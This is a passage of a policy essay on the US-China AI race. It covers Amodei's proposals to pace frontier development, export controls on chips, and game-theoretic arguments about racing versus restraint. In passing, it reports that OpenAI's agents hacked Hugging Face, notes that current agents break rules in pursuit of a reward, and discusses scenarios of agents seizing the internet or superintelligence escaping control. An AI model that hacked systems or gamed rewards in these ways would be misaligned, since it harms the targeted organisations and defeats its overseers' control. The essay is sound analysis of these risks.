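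A related worry is that early rules will fix the wrong standards, because nobody knows yet which methods of building or testing AI will last. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used in training, for example, can miss a cheaper model that learned from the output of a stronger one. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance for preferring "permissionless innovation", in which companies may try things without asking first, to the precautionary approach that it associates with Europe. Established companies may also help write the early rules and use them to keep competitors out. Andreessen compares this to the alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere campaigners against alcohol and the criminals who sold it both gained from a ban. The argument against early rules works well for mistakes that someone can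 correct afterwards, but less well for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

Finally, some ask who would decide what counts as safe. Days after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal department with power to approve frontier models. He expected its officials to hold back releases over "disinformation" and unwelcome opinions, and called the result a "surveillance and censorship state". Vance had said in Paris that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. The worry has some basis, since Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories and block releases. But a law can require tests for help with weapons or hacking without giving officials the power to judge opinions that Sacks fears. Officials can also have wide discretion without such a law. The Commerce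 Department's June 2026 order let them decide who could use a model, and Anthropic says that the order came without specifics.

### The premise that carries the argument

The speed-first case depends most on its third premise, that rules slow the country that obeys them while its rival carries on. Supporters of export controls accept the first two premises, and so do many people who want a slowdown, including Dario Amodei. The speed-first camp differs in believing that safety rules make the United States lose ground to China. That requires American developers to be delayed more than Chinese ones. If a rule delays American developers by three months and Chinese developers also fall three months behind schedule, the lead is unchanged.

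That could happen if Chinese developers depend on American ones. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues that they do, because they distil American models. It uses a comparison from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which the United States is a speedboat and China is a water skier behind it. When the boat slows down, so does the skier. If Chinese developers are this dependent, racing ahead won't widen the American lead much either.

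The comparison is probably overstated. A developer that copies can keep catching up with a rival that has paused, so a slowdown could shrink the American lead even if copying alone would never put China in front. It is also unclear how much Chinese developers copy. The House committee attributes "much" of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, but Beijing calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models, a White House official blamed illegally obtained Nvidia chips and remote access through Thailand. If copying and smuggling explain most of China's progress, Washington can protect its lead by stopping them, without giving up safety rules.

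Release dates would be the most useful evidence. The premise would fail for a particular rule if American developers complied with it and still released their models on time, or if Chinese progress slowed whenever American progress did. It would also be weaker if Beijing's own rules delayed Chinese developers by about as much. A rule that held up an American model for months while a Chinese rival closed the gap and kept the gain would support the premise. Vance, Sacks and Trump offer no such case in the statements quoted here. Sacks's six to nine months is an estimate of the American lead, and it doesn't show how much of that lead any particular rule would erase.

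## The case for keeping the lead and using it for safety

Some people accept most of the speed-first case and still want American developers to slow down. They agree that AI could decide which countries are strongest and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But they think that a powerful system built in a hurry could escape its makers' control, and then it would hardly matter which country had built it. So they want the United States and its allies to get well ahead and use part of the lead for safety. With a lead of nine months rather than a week, a country can give three months to testing and still be first.

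Leopold Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is one version of this view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has developed another in a series of essays since 2024. He has come to favor a slower pace but has supported keeping the lead throughout.

### From the entente to the slowdown

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which at that point relied on speed. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as the stick and offer countries that supported it a share of AI's benefits as the carrot.

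By January 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on care. Semafor summarised his 19,000-word essay of that month as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and said governments should be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He also described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and refuse to use AI for repression. Countries that met these standards could join, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

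Amodei explained why a lead matters by comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison may hold for a three-year gap, but David Sacks estimates the American lead at six to nine months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count.

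One argument for the value of a small lead is that it will grow as AI speeds up AI research. Amodei thinks this speedup has begun, but he also fears it could outrun human control and wants to limit it. If he succeeds, a lead of a few months will be safer to hold but less decisive.

### The July letter

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

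The open letter makes a narrow request. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the signatories want to be able to slow down later and do not call for a slowdown now. The letter mentions neither China nor an American lead, only the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, so an opponent of racing could have signed it as easily as Amodei did.

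More than 1,200 people signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

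The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools themselves before the government stepped in. So the letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems are worried and feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

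### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, developers could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check. He wrote that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

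He would first have each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, much the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

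Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that those supervisors have power because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, which the comparison leaves out. An evaluator without that backing can report that a developer broke a promise but can't make the developer stop.

In the next step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Without such an agreement, a national lead is of little use to any one company. If the United States is nine months ahead of China but OpenAI is only two weeks ahead of Anthropic, neither company has months to spare. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set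 AI's speed?* says Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to deal with this.

The last step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. The New Indian Express lists four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The AI writer Nathan Lambert similarly complained on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

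Other industry leaders quickly supported Amodei. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman matched only the first step, and Musk named no policy.

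Trump and Beijing both rejected a slowdown. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state-run *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the *Global Times*, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

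By November, Amodei (2026) had moved from promises to proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

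### Turning chips into months

Export controls matter so much to this camp because they are supposed to make the slowdown possible. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and more to run experiments and serve customers. A developer short of chips has to train smaller models, try fewer ideas or wait.

Suppose a chip shortage limits Chinese developers to nine months' worth of progress every twelve months. The American lead then grows by three months a year. American developers could instead slow down by a quarter and keep the same lead.

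The US Commerce Department introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and officials would refuse most applications. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

The Trump administration later loosened the controls, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending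 H200s to China. The approvals therefore provide little evidence so far of what Chinese developers would do with the chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address the loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues also describe a bipartisan push in Congress to go further. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

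Chip controls do less to stop distillation, so Amodei also wants measures against unauthorised distillation and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Whether the controls have widened the lead

Amodei calls export controls "a major contributor" to the American lead, but he doesn't say how many months they have added. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes most of the gap in computing power to them, but a lead in computing power is not the same as a lead in models. Kimi K3 almost matched the best American models even though the US had, by Dan Wang's estimate, a sevenfold advantage in computing capacity.

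There is some evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. DeepSeek's success with R1 a few months later is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because the company reported training the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 limits. That suggests the first version of the rules had a loophole, and is less informative about how well the later rules work.

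Export controls have probably left Chinese developers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have. Nobody knows how many months this has added to the US lead, because nobody can observe how large the lead would be without the controls.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two and says the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown. But if that lead is six to nine months and only American developers lose a year, China moves ahead. His claim holds only if Chinese developers also slow down, whether because they lack chips, because they have less to copy, or because Beijing agrees to it.

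### Who decides how the lead is spent

A developer with a comfortable lead isn't obliged to be careful, and could use the spare months to get further ahead. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts talented recruits and its rivals copy its practices to compete for them. He admits that this works better if the responsible company is in front, and that being in front "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and that others follow it in both racing and safety.

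Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026. But the companies chose when to pause and when to resume, so the public has to trust them to pause again when they have more to lose. The legal speed limits Amodei wants would address the objection much better than his company's record does.

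Some critics worry more about how Beijing would see the plan. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead. It cites a two-player model in which the side that is behind sprints while the leader pauses. In the model, that side stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

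Amodei's language may also make negotiating with China harder. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an "AI Cold War". A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after he has labelled it a "grave danger".

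This argument has decent replies. China's 2017 plan already listed high-end chips as a weakness, five years before the controls, so Beijing had a reason to build its own chip industry anyway. The controls also didn't prevent the two governments from agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than accepting second place.

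Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently behind. They want Washington to threaten throttling to win a deal that binds both countries. For the threat to work, Beijing has to believe that Washington will ease off in return, and a promise not to loosen export controls makes that harder to believe.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a financial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company "is currently winning that AI race", and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine but notes that it hasn't led Anthropic to delay the sale. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and expensive rules could hold back small American ones.

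The charge about small rivals is the weaker of the two. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups come anywhere near those thresholds, and the rules would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

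The charge about Chinese rivals is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic would gain from chip controls whether or not they made anyone safer. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November could help or hurt his company, depending on how Congress writes them. A cap on how far the most advanced developer may go would let slower rivals catch up with Anthropic, while a cap on everyone's rate of progress would keep Anthropic near the front.

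## The case against racing

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead and be careful. Opponents of racing think it shouldn't race at all, and they give two reasons that often appear together. The first is that the race is largely a story, which could come true if governments act on it. The second is that a real race to superintelligence would be a bad bet even for the country that won it. Someone who is sure that China is racing can't accept the first reason but can still accept the second.

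### A story that could come true

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race was a source of risk even if no race was under way. In 2021, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that "arms race" was the wrong term, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and military spending on it was too low to count as a build-up. He still worried that armed forces would cut corners on testing if they believed they were in a race.

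Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no sign in China's public statements or known spending that it was racing to AGI. He also thinks the race narrative does harm even if China never starts racing, because it creates mistrust that makes cooperation on AI harder.

The race narrative could become true through a security dilemma. Suppose American officials announce that they must build AGI first and fund a crash programme. Chinese officials then have to consider what an American victory would mean for them, and Americans have been fairly open about that. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite Amodei's 2024 essay, where he wrote that the democracies' military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect American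 racing to make a rival more afraid of domination. The rival may also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is no longer possible. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

Arbel and Tokson also think "race" is a poor description, because AI has no finish line. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* makes the same objection to Trump's AI Action Plan. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They say politicians who want that should say so openly.

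Competitors can also learn from the leader's work. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the leader speeds up, its pursuers may speed up with it, which Matt Sheehan compares to a speedboat towing a water skier. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and know-how that a rival can't download. Frontier AI depends on chips made with those machines, so part of the American lead may last longer than R1 suggests.

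R1 suggests that the rivalry is real, even if the narrative about it may be exaggerated. A Chinese developer was closely chasing an American one, and hardly needed American rhetoric to motivate it. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this. They think an American lead is valuable, as it would be in any other industry, but does not justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis of new rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and blames the arms race framing for a "deregulation sacrifice" at home.

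The claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is plausible but hard to test, and Arbel and Tokson give no example of a Chinese decision that American talk caused. There is also some tension between calling the race a fiction and warning that talk will start one. American talk of a race has been loud for years, and *Yellow Techno-Peril*, which criticises its racial side, observes that it became more prominent over five years despite warnings. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, found numerous ways to challenge the related idea of an AI cold war. If all that talk hasn't made China race, talk is probably a weak cause. A government crash programme would be a much stronger one, since Beijing could observe the spending and construction.

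### Three ways to lose

If the race is real, or soon will be, Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

A country that starts a race may not win it, and speed doesn't help much if a rival can steal the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level means keeping out the most capable state hackers. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get them to level four. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Slowing down wouldn't stop the theft either, but being first is worth less if a rival can copy a model soon after its developer has trained it.

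An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces under pressure might hand decisions to AI, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons, and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count each other's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war between them. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the risk of a conflict between China and the United States is already high.

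Rendall and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and even a groundless fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack.

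Rendall and colleagues think that loss of control could be the worst of the three dangers. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure that a very capable AI pursues the goals people intend (the alignment problem), and a race would leave them less time to find out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Safety research does need powerful models to study, as supporters of racing often say, but it also needs time with each one. Testing is also of little use if a developer feels unable to stop when a test finds its model dangerous.

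Nobody knows how likely this danger is. In the 2023 expert survey, 40% of researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The Hugging Face attack showed that current agents will break rules in pursuit of a reward, but it did not show that they would take over.

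Technical work can't remove some of the dangers. AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still help a dictator, or gradually take over decisions because every competitor delegates more of them to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the remedies for these problems are partly political and can't be hurried. Legislatures need time to write laws, and voters need information that governments in a race would prefer to keep secret. A race could therefore displace rules by producing AI models before the rules for them are written.

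Some people in industry and defence share the worry. Eric Schmidt, who chaired NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, whose company told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks in March 2025. They recalled the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since reasoned similarly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he was discussing putting AI into military systems, not building superintelligence.

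### From "winner takes all" to "self-defeating"

Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. The case for racing needs both premises. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. To be decisive, superintelligence must defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and it must arrive suddenly. If it came gradually, the rival could keep pace or intervene.
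2. A Chinese government that understands this will see an American project as a threat to its survival. It has reason to steal from the project, sabotage it or attack it before it succeeds.
3. The United States escapes this danger only if China is unaware, if the project stays secret or if China expects to win. Unawareness contradicts the premises. Secrecy is unlikely, because the project needs huge data centres, a great deal of power and many staff. And if China expects to win, the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.
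4. Suppose the United States finishes anyway. It must now control a system that can, by assumption, defeat any army, so losing control would be catastrophic. The sudden progress that made the system decisive also makes this more likely, because methods that controlled weaker models may fail and there is little time to invent new ones.
5. Suppose control holds. The company, project leader or officials in charge can now overpower their fellow Americans too. The democracy that the race was supposed to protect depends on their goodwill.
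6. Even the winner therefore risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home. Both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, and each has reason to race only if it expects the other to.

The argument is that the more decisive superintelligence would be, the more dangerous it is to race for it, and that there is less reason to race if it would be less decisive. The argument doesn't estimate how likely any of these disasters is.

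But the third step has a gap. China might come to understand superintelligence later, even if it doesn't now. An American who expects this could want to build it before then without contradicting any premise. That plan is less plausible when American politicians talk publicly about winning, which could alert China.

The argument also does not apply to the race to adopt AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

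Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner, in arguing for a healthy lead, assumed that China would not attack as the United States approached superintelligence and that Washington would choose to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

### When restraint makes sense

Supporters of racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Their opponents think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

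Payoffs show the difference most clearly. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the two countries, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
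| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Showing that a mutual race is dangerous isn't enough to remove the incentive to race. If the payoff when both countries race, set at 2 in the case for racing, falls to 1, each country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Opponents also need to show that mutual restraint is better than racing alone. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether victory would bring domination and point to the benefits of cooperation, while Katzke and Futerman emphasise the harm the winner might suffer. Someone who thinks the United States could win alone and safely, and remain a democracy, has no reason to accept either revision.

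The payoffs also determine how likely it must be that a rival will hold back before restraint is the better bet. The chance has to be above one in nine with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and above one in three with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, and the required chance depends heavily on their size. If Katzke and Futerman's payoff for domination by a rival were -20 instead of 0, a country would have to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back.

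Katzke and Futerman's own paper gives an example of why a country might race anyway. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead if the United States holds back. Because it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something, such as an agreement that each side can check, reduces the 20% to less than 10%.

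### Whether anyone could check

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also expose military secrets. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't yet widely used in the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions. Satellites could spot its enormous data centres, and auditors and whistleblowers could reveal some of what satellites miss. If both sides really prefer restraint, they can accept imperfect checks.

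The fit looks worse now than when they wrote. Developers sell frontier models to ordinary businesses and also use them to help build the next generation, so it is hard to say where a commercial product ends and a superintelligence project begins, and satellite images won't resolve that. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore give researchers years to work on safety without providing lasting safety.

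Plans for enforcement are even less developed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but find few concrete proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would instead rely on deterrence, with each country threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. That requires less trust, but if developers learned to keep hackers out, missile strikes might be the only way left to carry out the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this scheme would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

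### If China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the claim that the race is only a story is false. The warning that talk of a race could start one would also come too late to prevent it, even if American talk had helped to start it.

The claim that racing is a bad bet would hold only in part. A race would still risk war and loss of control, so both governments would still gain from an agreement to stop. But the trust dilemma doesn't support stopping alone, because in every column of the table, a country whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to such a rival, partly because human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, which would change the payoffs.

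Some safety measures don't depend on what China does. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence. Washington could do this even during a race, and it would risk less of the American lead than a unilateral pause would. Sharing might still reduce that lead, since methods that make AI more obedient can also make it more useful.

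## Whether China is racing and how it regulates AI

The argument for restraint is much weaker if China is certain to race. Most of the public evidence suggests the Chinese government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and make its own chips. But some of the country's leading developers want AGI, and the government could have plans it hasn't published.

China has binding rules on AI, and in 2023 they delayed new models for months, so the simple claim that China puts speed before rules is false. But most of these rules concern what AI tells the public, and they do much less about systems that could escape human control.

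### Plans, money and chips

Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and were not aiming for AGI. The national AI Plus programme is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices. Chan said on the Brookings podcast that China was convinced that AI matters but not fixated on AGI.

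*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a working group of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models help China by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics networks and robots. The commission wanted an American Manhattan Project for AGI, so it has no obvious reason to play down a Chinese race to AGI. That makes this account of part of China's effort more convincing.

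Chan says "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, is a major priority in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, but Chinese chips would help in any kind of AI race. The emphasis on robots is better evidence of which race China is running, because a robot can be useful on a car assembly line long before anyone builds AGI.

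Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. But Chinese spending is growing quickly. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that Tencent's capital spending rose 176% from a year earlier to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion).

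China's low spending on AI is weaker evidence about its aims than it looks. Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips, and Chan says they work on efficiency largely out of necessity. A country that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less than the United States. Beijing's decision to make embodied AI a key target of its new $138 billion venture capital fund is stronger evidence, because it was a choice about how to use money it had.

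There is also little sign that Beijing has pooled the country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* uses data from the government's registry of AI services to argue that private companies drive development. Frontier developers pursue different specialities, while local governments compete to attract them. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe what three of them saw at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. They say local leaders are assessed on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so each leader has a reason to want an AI company nearby.

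A crash programme would probably pool chips and researchers from rival companies in one project. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on hardware in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Relying on foreign partners is a risky way to run a secret race, because the US government can try to cut off access, as it did in November, but Chinese developers may have no better option.

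### Reasons to think China is racing

DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, reviewed eight companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (also called Z.AI), for its December 2025 AI Safety Index. It described all eight as "racing toward AGI" or superintelligence, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. A Zhipu co-founder told Elon Musk that China would match Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking-capable model, before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*.

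Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that AGI means AI "smart enough to do human work", and that it is one long-term goal among several. That would be close to what American developers call AGI, but unlike them, the Chinese developers don't seem to believe that whoever builds it first wins everything. A company that doesn't believe this can want AGI without racing for it in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense.

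A company's ambitions are harder to separate from its government's when the government owns part of the company. Graylin and colleagues say DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state will support it. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups, though companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

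Beijing has also started to tighten its control over AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers immediately, even though the list is still a draft. It is unclear which ways of sharing an AI model abroad would count as exports.

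Tight control of technology is one expected sign of a race to AGI. But in recent years Beijing has used this list to gain leverage over other countries through rare earths, magnets and battery materials, and it may want the same leverage from AI. Developers at the Shanghai conference also said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing model weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed, or that the proposed limits may have been narrow.

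China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, as Chan told the committee. That supports the idea of a military AI race, but it is weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a drone doesn't need general intelligence to find a target.

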